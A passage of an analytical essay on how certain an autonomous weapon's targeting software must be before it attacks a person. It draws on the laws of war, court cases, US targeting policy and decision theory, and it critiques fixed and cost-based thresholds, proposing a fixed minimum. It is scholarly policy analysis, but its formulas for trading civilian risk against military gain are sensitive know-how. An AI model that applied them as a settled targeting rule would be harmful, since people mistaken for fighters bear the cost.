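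Under Article 50(1), attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. Attackers who doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action must presume that the enemy is not. Article 57(2)(a)(i) also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

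A threshold is a poor way to represent the duty to verify. A score of 0.96 passes a threshold of 0.95 even if ten more seconds of watching would settle the matter. Under Article 57, an attacker who can safely keep watching for those ten seconds probably has to do so.

The presumption for objects also excludes means of transport, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Article 52(3) would not cover a truck in the prototype's convoy, although Article 50(1) would cover a driver whose status was in doubt. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects the presumption does not cover.

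Taken literally, Article 50(1) protects anyone whose status is in any doubt, so the threshold τ would have to be 1 and no robot could ever fire at a person. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. The diplomats who negotiated the treaty left open how certain an attacker must be. They rejected an Australian proposal to protect people until someone had "otherwise established" their status, and a Belgian and British proposal to protect people until there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act.

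The negotiators replaced "presumed" with "considered" in Article 50. Nasu and Watts read this as a deliberate move away from formal presumptions, with their burdens and standards of proof, towards a rule that a soldier could apply. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that the change did not affect the meaning. Neither reading establishes how much doubt rules out an attack.

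### How states, the Red Cross and judges read "doubt"

Several states have narrowed the rule. Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. France made a similar reservation about protecting its forces. Norway's military manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The exceptions for protecting troops should give a robot's commander less justification for attacking than they give a soldier, because a robot has no life to lose by holding fire. They could still matter if the robot is defending people.

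The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, also sets no fixed level of certainty. In its 2005 study of customary law, it calls for a careful assessment of whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". In its 2009 guidance, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, it asks attackers to be as certain as they reasonably can be in the circumstances. Those circumstances include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

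Under the ICRC's approach, attackers with better sensors must be more certain before they attack. A commander whose drone can circle a house for an hour can reasonably achieve more certainty than a soldier being shot at from the house, so a level of doubt that would excuse the soldier may not excuse the commander.

International judges have assessed attacks by what it was reasonable for the attacker to believe. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. Under that judgment, ICTY's *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify their targets. They may not attack a person if it is unreasonable, given the information they have, to believe that the person is a combatant. To assess proportionality, the judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person"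 in the attacker's position could have expected.

In the 2004 case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the tribunal's appeal judges added that the rule of doubt governs what soldiers should do, but in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove that the victim was a civilian. An acquittal therefore doesn't show that the attacker was sure enough to fire.

Expert manuals are not binding, and they don't supply a number either. Under the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, a person is protected when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hold fire. That test may help a court judge a past attack, but it is circular for an engineer choosing τ, who needs to know how much doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold fire. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, the experts agreed that "some doubt" doesn't make an attack unlawful, but they called the level of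 doubt that does "unsettled".

The lower limit on certainty is clearer. Bothe, Partsch and Solf wrote that attackers must rely on information and not mere speculation, and Schmitt and Schauss found no opposition to that minimum. But it is so low that it would hardly restrain a robot with a working sensor.

### Letting the value of the target set the standard

Michael Schmitt is a professor of international law and Michael Schauss a US Army lawyer. They argue that treating the required certainty as a single threshold reflects neither how armed forces choose targets nor the balance the law strikes between military necessity and humanity. Under their framework, attackers may accept more doubt about a more valuable target. With simpler symbols than theirs, an attack is lawful if

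V × (p × k × n) > H × ((1 − p) × k)

The left side is the expected military gain. V is the value of the effect the attacker wants, p is the chance that the identification is right, k is the chance that the attack kills or damages whatever it is aimed at, and n is the degree to which the death or damage would bring about that effect. The right side is the expected harm from a mistake, where H is the weight given to the harm to a misidentified person or object.

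Their example is an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. Live video of the commander walking in makes p higher than an informant's tip from several days ago does. Concrete walls make k lower than wooden ones do. n is high if the group would fall apart without its leader and low if a capable deputy is ready to take over.

When k is the same on both sides, it cancels out and the condition becomes

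p > H / (H + nV)

With n set to 1, the certainty an attacker needs depends only on how V compares with H:

| Value of the effect, compared with the harm of a mistake | Certainty needed |
|---|---|
| Ten times as great | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One-tenth as great | 91% |
| One-nineteenth as great | 95% |

Schmitt and Schauss give no such figures. They warn against using the formula mechanically, because nobody can measure these values exactly, and they leave commanders to judge when they are certain enough. Still, the table shows that the formula would permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian if the target were valuable enough. Schmitt and Schauss accept that disrupting enemy command might justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification". This position is hard to reconcile with a rule that protects people in cases of doubt.

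They support the framework by comparing it with proportionality, which already allows more civilian harm when the military advantage is greater. But proportionality applies to civilians whom the attacker is not aiming at. No military advantage makes it lawful to aim at a known civilian, so it is unclear why a large advantage should permit a high risk of doing so. Their best reply is probably that every army accepts some risk of misidentification, and that the ICRC's list of circumstances includes the harm a wrong decision could do to the attacker's forces. This seems a good reason to let the stakes affect how much doubt is acceptable, but a weak reason to let them do so without limit. Attackers also estimate the value of their own targets and have an obvious reason to overestimate it.

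Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, prefers tiers of certainty borrowed from US law on police searches. Corn would require only "reasonable suspicion" to attack soldiers and military equipment. The standard rises to "probable cause" for objects normally in civilian use, and to a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) for civilians taking part in the fighting. Attacking an irregular fighter away from active battlefields would require something like "clear and convincing" proof.

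Corn's scheme is closer to the 2009 governor, which has a separate threshold for each class of target. But Corn's scheme also varies with the setting, and its lowest tier suits a conventional battle in which nearly everyone in uniform is an enemy. A robot that used this tier in a town would be applying a standard designed for a much higher base rate of enemies.

### For and against presuming that people are civilians

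The opposite approach is to firmly presume that everyone is a civilian. The first edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, a legal guide for American forces published in 2015, rejected this. It said that customary law contained no such presumption and that one would demand a degree of certainty that didn't "account for the realities of war".

The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. According to a footnote, the presumption doesn't bring in the complex rules of evidence that courts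 use.

The case for a presumption is that the attacker is better able to produce evidence. The attacker has the sensors and usually chooses when to shoot, while a man walking down a road cannot prove anything to a drone. A presumption also settles what to do when there is no information. The 2009 governor already works this way for identity, since it never permits an attack on an unidentified target.

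Nasu and Watts think the revision goes too far. The treaty rule applies only when there is doubt, but American soldiers must now start by treating everything around them as civilian. They ask whether this will make troops hesitate, and expect it to expose troops to more accusations of unlawful killing. The earlier manual had also warned that fighters would exploit a presumption of civilian status by hiding among civilians, which could put civilians in more danger. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) likewise argues that the change could endanger both civilians and troops.

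The worry about hesitation applies less to a robot, unless troops depend on it for protection. The worry about hiding is harder to dismiss, because fighters already gain by looking like civilians whenever their enemy obeys the law, and a presumption might increase that gain. But an army that dropped the presumption to discourage hiding would put civilians at greater risk because of what the fighters among them do.

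For software, the wording of the presumption matters less than the evidence needed to rebut it. If any indication that a person is a fighter is enough, a score of 0.6 might suffice. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, Voss (2023) calls the legal changes significant but finds that they create confusion about how to implement them.

### American standards in late 2026

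In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops needed "positive identification", which their rules of engagement defined as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. Israel used the same phrase to describe its standard in Gaza in 2014.

Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* treats "reasonable certainty" as a sliding scale. It can mean little certainty for a small unit under fire and nearly complete certainty for a senior commander with weeks to plan. On this view, no single threshold τ can represent "reasonable certainty" for all missions.

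"Near certainty" comes from the Obama administration's 2013 rules for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, which required near certainty both that the terrorist target was present and that no non-combatants would be harmed. PBS quoted a government spokesman who said that these standards gave civilians more protection than the law requires. According to the essay on reasonable certainty, however, the law itself may require near certainty when officials have plenty of intelligence, several chances to attack and no troops at risk. In a statement on the American Civil Liberties Union's website, one of its lawyers criticized "near certainty" as a vague and permissive term.

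The 2013 rules require near certainty that a particular leader is present, but this is a policy choice. If everyone in a house is an enemy fighter, the laws of war don't forbid a strike just because the leader may be absent. The condition about non-combatants is closer to the governor's problem, because it also limits doubt about whether the target is a fighter. An attacker who is 95% sure that a man is a fighter can be at most 95% sure that killing him will harm no civilian.

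President Biden's 2022 rules also required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, as Kokotakis (2023) reported. President Trump rescinded them on 30 January 2025 and brought back the rules from his first term, according to the White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026). The reinstated text, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), still requires near certainty that non-combatants won't be harmed, but lets officials approve variations. Before releasing the text, officials blacked out the standard for how certain an attacker must be that the target is present. Just Security, relying on press reports, gives that standard as reasonable certainty. The rules cover counterterrorism operations, so they wouldn't set the standard for a robot fighting another state's army.

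The 2023 presumption of civilian status still appears to be in force in December 2026, since the Pentagon doesn't seem to have withdrawn it. But a reviewer who reads only the manual would miss that other rules have loosened, and that the people and offices that help commanders follow such rules have changed a great deal. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a 2025 directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that relaxed limits on strikes and widened the range of people commanders could target. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that American forces have killed hundreds of non-combatants since the cuts, and that the reaction may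 lead to a partial reversal.

### Killing under doubt

The law leaves so much to judgement that moral arguments are needed to help decide how sure an attacker must be. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, sets a minimum level of certainty that applies however valuable the target is. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his position, an attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief instead of suspending judgement. If the only evidence were a blurred image that slightly resembles a fighter, it could meet the first requirement but would fail the second.

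Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires depends on what would happen if the attacker held fire. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a much larger number, a reasonable belief that they are insurgents is enough.

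The certainty Haque requires rises quickly as the target becomes less dangerous, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is worse than letting one die. Someone who only wanted to minimise innocent deaths would treat the two as equally bad. If sparing a fighter would lead to one innocent death, that person would attack whenever the target was more than 50% likely to be a fighter. If killing an innocent person is four times as bad as letting one die, the threshold rises to 80%. If sparing the fighter would lead to four innocent deaths, it falls back to 50%. With more deaths it would fall further if Haque did not set a minimum. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque imports philosophical ideas into the law. They may be right about the law as it stands, but their objection doesn't answer Haque's moral claim.

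Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, is more sceptical of thresholds. *In Dubious Battle* (2018) considers how someone who believes in a right not to be killed should act under uncertainty. Lazar argues that a threshold like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" leads to implausible results, and prefers a version of decision theory, which multiplies the moral weight of each possible outcome by its probability. This approach can still give killing an innocent person much more weight than failing to save one.

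Lazar also argued in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) that a killing is worse if it carried a higher risk of killing an innocent person, even if the victim turns out to be a fighter. The 2009 governor can't take this into account, because it ignores how far a score exceeds τ.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described one problem with moral thresholds in 2006, using skiers who may be about to cause a fatal avalanche. Suppose there are two skiers, each 96% likely to be a deliberate killer, and the threshold is 95%. Shooting either one is permissible. But if the probabilities are independent, the chance that both are killers is only 92%, so a single decision to shoot both seems to be forbidden. Whether the shooter acts wrongly would then depend on whether the shootings count as one decision or two.

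Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold protects each person separately. Each skier has a right not to be shot on weak evidence, and the presence of another skier doesn't weaken the evidence against the first. This seems a good answer for a governor that checks people one at a time, but it doesn't address the total number of innocent people who die, which a commander also has to care about.

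### Ninety-eight fighters and two civilians

Even a very high probability may rest on the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose a commander knows that 98 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters and two are civilians, but a drone can't tell which are which. Each man is 98% likely to be a fighter, which passes a threshold of 0.95. May the drone attack one of them on that statistic alone?

Legal philosophers call this the proof paradox. In a well-known 1977 version, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely than not, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a case against a random spectator on that figure alone. Raising the figure to 98% makes a mistake less likely, but the evidence still has nothing to do with what that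 particular spectator did.

In the compound, the statistic would be the same whether the drone had picked a fighter or a civilian. The drone would still classify this man as a fighter if he were a civilian, so its classification fails Nozick's tracking condition, which Devitt applies to soldiers and weapons. Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made a similar point about courts in 2012. Judith Jarvis Thomson had argued in 1986 that evidence against a person should be causally connected to the fact in dispute, as a witness's memory is to what the witness saw.

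A threshold on the final probability makes things worse for the two civilians, because almost nothing they do can bring them below it. The odds that a random man is a fighter are 49 to 1. Suppose that one man behaves in a way that is two and a half times as common among civilians as among fighters. His odds of being a fighter fall to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95.1%, which is still above the threshold. If the drone attacks ten random men, there is a 19% chance that it will kill at least one civilian, and if it attacks all 100, it will kill both.

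The reply is that all evidence is partly statistical. A classifier's score depends on how often similar images showed fighters in the past, and even a uniform is evidence only because few civilians wear one. Insisting on individual evidence can also lead to more civilian deaths. If a drone attacked 100 people flagged by the sensor in the earlier example, in an area where half the people are fighters, about five would be civilians, compared with two in the compound. The three additional civilians would have good reason to object to a rule that preferred the less accurate evidence.

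War also differs from a trial because attackers may target fighters for belonging to a group, without proving that they have done anything. Many states treat any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target, while the ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat role. The Reiss Center on Law and Security notes that such groups often have no uniforms or formal membership, so states must infer membership from signs such as what people do for the group. If the compound is a training camp that admits few outsiders, a man's presence there is evidence about him, because he is probably there as a fighter. If the fighters had taken over a village and herded its last two residents into the compound, a man's presence there would show very little about him.

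The law is unclear here. A 2% doubt may not be "substantial" in the British sense, so a lawyer could defend the shot if nobody could learn more and waiting were dangerous. If the drone could watch the men for an hour, the duty to verify would probably forbid the shot. The commander might instead bomb the compound as a military base and treat the two civilians as incidental casualties, which could be lawful if their deaths were not excessive compared with the military advantage. Uncomfortably, the bombing could be easier to justify than 100 aimed shots that kill the same two people.

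Before treating someone as an identified fighter, a governor could require both a high overall probability and evidence about that person which by itself favours "fighter". People in a market would still be protected by the low base rate of fighters there, and a man in a compound could not be identified as a fighter just because the base rate there is high. The robot would miss some fighters because it could learn nothing about them individually. That seems acceptable when it has time to look again, but much harder to defend when those fighters are about to kill people.

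### What it would take for a weapon to know its target

Devitt uses several theories of knowledge to ask what a weapon would need to know what it is attacking. According to reliabilism, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. This is practical for AI systems whose workings nobody fully understands, because testers can check their reliability from the outside, as they would with a thermometer. But a drone that called every man in the compound a fighter would be right 98% of the time, so reliabilism alone would seem to let it "know" that a random man is a fighter without looking at him.

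The philosopher Ernest Sosa's theory handles this case better. Sosa calls a belief "apt" if it is accurate because of the believer's skill. If a skilled archer's arrow hits the bullseye only because of a gust of wind, the shot is accurate but not apt. A drone that is right about a random man in the compound is right because of who happens to be there, not because of any skill at telling fighters from civilians.

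This difference suggests a test that is needed even for a well-calibrated system. A system that gave every man in the compound a score of 0.98 would be perfectly calibrated there, but it couldn't distinguish the two civilians from the fighters. Testers could keep the compound and the base rate the same, replace a fighter with a civilian, and see whether the score falls below τ. They could also place a known fighter in an ordinary street and see whether the score rises above τ. A system that responded more to the setting than to the person would fail at least one of these tests.

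Devitt accepts that soldiers act on rational beliefs that fall short of knowledge, and that they are excused for mistakes if they did their best to follow the law. Devitt would hold a machine to a stricter standard, but leaves open how competent it would have to be before anyone used it in combat. No system would pass the replacement test every time, so someone would still have to decide how many civilians it would be acceptable for the machine to fail to recognise.

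## Choosing a threshold, and whether it should be fixed

The law gives no number for τ, so whoever sets it has to judge how much worse it is to attack the wrong person than to let a lawful target go. Decision theory converts that judgement into a threshold. Let p be the calibrated probability that a target is lawful, B the gain from a correct attack and L the loss from a wrongful one, both measured against holding fire. An attack gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than harm only if

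pB > (1 − p)L

or, rearranged,

p > L / (L + B)

If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 90%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. Schmitt and Schauss's framework leads to a condition of the same form.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which deals with how people share decisions with machines, gives separate values to attacking a real target, missing one, attacking a non-target by mistake and correctly leaving a non-target alone. On that approach, B is the difference in value between hitting a lawful target and missing it, so it includes whatever the fighter would go on to do, not just the value of the fighter's death. B is large for a gunman who is about to shoot someone and may be very small for a cook in an army camp.

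### The ratio behind every threshold

Conversely, anyone who chooses τ acts as if L were τ/(1 − τ) times as large as B, whether or not they have thought about it.

| Threshold | Implied loss from a wrongful engagement, compared with the gain from a correct one | Expected wrongful engagements per 1,000 attacks if every target only just passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 times | 100 |
| 95% | 19 times | 50 |
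| 99% | 99 times | 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 times | 1 |

A commander who sets the threshold at 0.95 because it sounds strict has in effect chosen a ratio of 19 to 1. The engineer who picked the default may have had a different ratio in mind, or none.

Robot designers already choose thresholds from costs. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a method for robots that either act or defer to some fallback. The designer tries different thresholds on a set of test cases and keeps the one with the lowest expected cost:

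J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ))

Cov(τ) is the share of cases in which the robot acts, Risk(τ) is its error rate in those cases, and the two C terms are the penalties for an error and for deferring. In this method τ is a cap on uncertainty, so a lower value is stricter. When the penalty for an error was little more than the penalty for deferring, the best cap was 1.0, which lets the robot act every time. When it was 20 times the penalty for deferring, the best cap was 0.236.

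If the uncertainty measure had been a calibrated chance of error, the best cap at that ratio would have been 0.05. The difference suggests that an army can't copy a threshold from one system to another, even if it agrees with how the threshold weighs errors against deferrals. The method also leaves the designer to choose that weighting, and it assumes that deferring is always equally bad. That would be a poor assumption for a weapon, because holding fire is far worse when the fighter is aiming at someone than when he is asleep.

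### How many mistakes a threshold allows

A threshold applies to one attack at a time. If an army carries out 1,000 attacks with an average calibrated confidence of 98%, about 20 of them will be wrongful. If the errors are independent, the number will usually be between 11 and 29. If the errors share a cause, such as a bad software update, the expected number is still 20, but a much higher total becomes more likely.

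A set of attacks with a high average confidence can include some very doubtful ones. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attacks had a confidence of 99% and the other 100 had 89%. The average is still 98%, but the 100 doubtful attacks account for 11 of the 20 expected mistakes. A threshold of 95% would have blocked all 100, which is a good reason to set a standard for each attack as well as for the campaign.

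On the other hand, a threshold limits the rate of mistakes, not their number. If software lets an army attack 10,000 targets instead of 1,000, each at 98% confidence, the army should expect 200 wrongful attacks instead of 20. Under the formula, with a ratio of 19 to 1, this is still a success because the gains from 9,800 correct attacks outweigh the losses from 200 wrongful ones. Anyone who disagrees must either put the ratio above 49 to 1, where gains and losses balance, or deny that benefits to some people can make up for the deaths of others. An army could also limit the total directly, for example by stopping to review its methods once the expected number of wrongful attacks reached five, which at 98% confidence would happen after 250 attacks.

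### What Arkin's threshold fixes

Arkin's threshold τ is fixed during a mission but can change between missions, depending on the context. It could therefore be lower in a demilitarised zone, where there are supposed to be few civilians, than in a crowded city. However, farmers live in a village inside the southern half of the Korean demilitarised zone.

Arkin did not propose one value of τ for all wars, so objections to a universal threshold do not apply to his design. It is less clear whether τ should stay the same throughout a mission, and whether anything should limit the value a commander chooses for the next one. The published description gives no lower limit, so a commander could set τ at 0.6 for a city, and the governor would apply it just as it would apply 0.99.

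### The case for fixing it

The most practical argument for a fixed threshold concerns testing. If testers know that τ will be 0.95, they can count how many civilians the system classes as combatants at that setting. They can rescore the same trials at other settings, but a system that made no mistakes at 0.95 may make many at 0.8, so someone would have to approve every value the robot might use in the field.

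A fixed threshold also makes investigations simpler. After a bad strike, an investigator can compare the score in the robot's log with one known number. If τ can change, the investigator also has to find out what it was at the time of the strike, who or what changed it, and whether the change was justified. Commanders and friendly troops can also more easily predict what a robot will do if its threshold doesn't change during a battle.

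Operators under time pressure are also badly placed to reconsider how sure they ought to be. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, reports that it has worked better to move some critical tasks to an earlier stage, so that operators make fewer decisions under pressure. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan took more account of risks to civilians when it planned operations, for example by using surveillance to establish what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. The available data suggest that these changes reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the mission.

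This example supports a fixed threshold only indirectly, because the force changed several things, none of which was a number like τ. It also supports preparing for each place separately, since activity that is normal in one valley may be suspicious in the next. It is therefore better evidence for setting τ before each mission than for using the same τ on every mission.

### The case against

*Removable Defects* (2026) covers automated systems that must either act or pass a task on, and it takes its rule for setting the threshold from work that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. The best threshold depends on how much a false alarm wastes and how much harm a miss does, so it is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The same detector should become more cautious as the stakes rise, and a system whose threshold nobody can adjust is badly built. This argument only partly applies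 to weapons, because holding fire can lead to deaths, whereas passing a task on usually wastes time or money. Higher stakes in a battle may therefore call for a higher or a lower threshold.

Waiting makes the strongest case for a threshold that moves. Suppose a drone can keep watching a man until it is certain who he is, but if he is a fighter, there is a chance q that he will escape first. Firing now is better than waiting only if

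p > L / (L + qB)

If L is 19 times B, the threshold is 95% when the man is sure to escape, 97.4% when he has a 50% chance of escaping, and 99.5% when he has a 10% chance. A man who is 96% likely to be a fighter and has a 50% chance of escaping would pass a fixed threshold of 95%, even though it would be better to keep watching and let half of such fighters get away. These figures assume that further surveillance would settle whether he is a fighter. In practice it rarely does so completely, so the true thresholds would be somewhat lower, but they would still rise as the chance of escape fell.

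Other alternatives to firing have a similar effect. If soldiers could capture the man and gain nine-tenths as much as they would by killing him, the attack would add only a tenth of B. The threshold would again be about 99.5%, if we ignore the harm of detaining the wrong person.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how hard it is to become more certain, which varies from case to case. Moving from 95% to 99% takes about five times as much evidence, measured as a likelihood ratio, and one more independent report like the patrol's in the earlier example would supply it. In other cases, the extra certainty can be unobtainable. More pictures of the man guarding a farm with a rifle, for example, would not show whether he was a farmer.

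A single threshold also suits some classes better than others. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) describes robots that learn from a human teacher and ask for help when they are unsure. In one of its examples, a fixed threshold worked well for one class of data but marked 42% of the points in another as uncertain. Such a threshold makes a learning robot ask for unnecessary lessons, and it could make a weapon pass up many lawful targets for little gain in safety.

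The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each boundary between classes. Arkin's design has one threshold for each class, which solves part of the problem. But software could mistake a farmer, a police officer or an allied soldier for an enemy combatant, and it may make some of these mistakes at much higher scores than others.

People also use "certain enough" for several different decisions. Schmitt and Schauss list confirming that a target is a military objective, deciding whether possible harm counts as collateral damage, and deciding whether attackers must take further precautions. One threshold can't serve all of these. If there is a 30% chance that a family is in the house next door, a commander shouldn't leave them out of the estimate of civilian harm just because that chance is below a 95% threshold.

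### Scores and probabilities

A classifier trained on equal numbers of combatants and civilians gives scores that are too high wherever combatants are less than half the population. For the true probability to be 95%, the score would have to be about 0.997 where 5% of people are combatants and 0.999 where 2% are. A fixed threshold of 0.95 on this score would therefore be far too low in a town where few people are combatants.

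That is a good argument against fixing a threshold on raw scores, but it doesn't apply to a fixed threshold on p. Bayes' rule has already included the base rate in p, so 95% means the same thing in a barracks and a market. The ResQu model shows this from the other side, because it compares the strength of the evidence with a threshold that depends on the base rate and the value of each outcome. In the symbols used here, with P for the base rate, an attack is worthwhile if the likelihood ratio is greater than

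[(1 − P) / P] × (L / B)

When L is 19 times B, this gives the likelihood ratios in the earlier table of base rates. The likelihood ratio needed is 49 times as high in an area where 2% of people are combatants as in one where half are, although the threshold on p is 95% in both.

A commander who knows that p includes the base rate shouldn't raise τ in a town merely because most people there are civilians, since that would count the same fact twice. There may be other reasons to raise it, such as the base rate being a guess or the classifier being less reliable among crowds and market stalls. If the army knows the base rate only as a range, comparing the lower end of the resulting range for p with τ already allows for uncertainty about the base rate.

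No choice of τ fixes a classifier that is confidently wrong. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues showing that when a decision-making system is limited in what it can do, a cut-off on its own confidence is not the best rule for when it should stop and pass the task on. The designer therefore needs a separate detector. In a governor, the detector could be software that looks for signs that a scene is unlike anything in the training data and blocks the attack even if λ is 0.99.

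### A minimum that context can only raise

One compromise is to fix a minimum threshold for all missions and let commanders set a higher one. If the minimum for attacks on people is 95%, the threshold for each such attack is 95% or the figure from the formula with waiting included, whichever is higher. The cases below use invented ratios.

| Target | Loss compared with gain | Chance of losing the target by waiting | Threshold from the formula | Threshold with the minimum |
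|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman firing into a crowd | Equal | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Armed man in open country | 9 times | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Armed man on a farm track | 19 times | 50% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Man in a house under surveillance | 99 times | 10% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

This keeps much of the benefit of testing a fixed threshold. Everyone who passes a higher threshold also passes the minimum, so raising τ above 0.95 can't add to the number of civilians whom the system wrongly identified when tested at 0.95. But it can increase the share of attacks that are wrongful if the highest scores are unreliable. Suppose 100 targets score between 0.95 and 0.99, including two civilians, and another 20 score higher, also including two civilians. Raising τ to 0.99 cuts the number of wrongful attacks from four to two but raises their share from about 3% to 10%. Testers would therefore still need to check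 calibration at the top of the scale.

The compromise also fits the legal argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that distinction governs how people use weapons, so the important question is when commanders must take greater care. The article rejects a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons but accepts limits on when and where armies may use them. A higher threshold in a crowded street would be one such limit.

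The minimum does the most harm in the first row of the table. If a man is 90% likely to be the gunman and firing would save one innocent life, holding fire leads to more innocent deaths on average. Haque's case for accepting more doubt in an emergency is strongest here. In practice, seeing someone shoot is such strong evidence that p would often be above 95% anyway, and a soldier on the scene could still fire. Emergencies are also easy to claim and hard to verify afterwards. These points make the harmful cases rarer, but some would remain, and anyone who supports a minimum has to accept them.

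A 95% minimum could be absurd for an incoming missile, because a ship may sink before its defences reach that certainty, and destroying a decoy by mistake does little harm. But mistaking a crewed aircraft for a missile kills people, as happened with Patriot. It seems sensible to apply the minimum wherever a mistake could kill someone who isn't an enemy, and to set separate rules for objects with nobody in or near them.

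Assertions that forbid an attack need the opposite arrangement, a fixed maximum threshold that context can only lower. If a 5% chance that a building is a mosque is enough to block an attack, a commander could lower the threshold to 1% for a city full of mosques but could not raise it to 60%.

A commander who can't lower τ could still get around the minimum by assuming a higher base rate. The earlier proposal to also require evidence about the individual would help if that evidence had to meet a separate minimum. For example, if the governor always required a likelihood ratio of at least 19, no assumption about the district could make up for weak evidence about the person.

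The formula can't determine the minimum, because for some targets it gives 50% or less. The 95% figure is only an example. A real minimum would have to be based on a legal or moral view about how much doubt is unacceptable, regardless of the potential gain.

### Valuable targets

Without a minimum level of certainty, a cost-based threshold lets attackers accept more doubt about more valuable targets. A farmer who looks like a general would have less protection than one who looks like a private, though neither has done anything to deserve less.

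With a fixed minimum, the threshold can still vary with the target's value, but it can't fall below 95%. A low-value target would need more certainty than that, and a general would still need at least 95%. High value could instead justify more effort to identify the target. An army might keep a drone over a house for a week to identify a general, but only for an hour to identify a private.

One objection to a minimum threshold is that it wastes opportunities. If killing one commander would save 1,000 lives, holding fire at 94% certainty seems perverse. The best answer is that attackers tend to overestimate the value of their targets. If the true ratio of loss to gain is 19 to 1 but the attacker overestimates the gain fivefold, the formula gives a threshold of 79% instead of 95%. Attackers who choose the targets that look most valuable will also tend to pick those whose value they have overestimated,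 much as the winner of an auction has often paid too much. This suggests that software should not lower its threshold because of such an estimate, though it doesn't show that a minimum is right in every case.

### The objection to calculating at all

Some critics think nobody should reduce such judgements to numbers. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues this in detail in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), edited by Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis. The chapter is about moral responsibility for autonomous attacks, but much of it also applies to certainty thresholds.

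Schwarz first discusses philosophers who use formal arguments to defend autonomous weapons. One of them, Eric Riesen, argued in 2022 that commanders must spare their own troops lethal, moral and psychological risk if a less risky method would achieve the same good goal without violating justice or making the world worse. Schwarz points out that it is unclear how to measure a worse world. The weights in such arguments tend to come from the philosopher's largely unexplained intuitions, yet the results look precise and objective. The same objection applies to L and B. A threshold of 95% reflects someone's opinion that killing a farmer is 19 times as bad as killing a fighter is good, even though it can look like an engineering result.

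The choice of what to count also matters. In some of the work that Schwarz criticises, the main moral problem is the psychological harm that killing does to soldiers, and the people they kill hardly feature. The formula for τ does include the victim, as L, but only as a quantity that a large enough B can outweigh.

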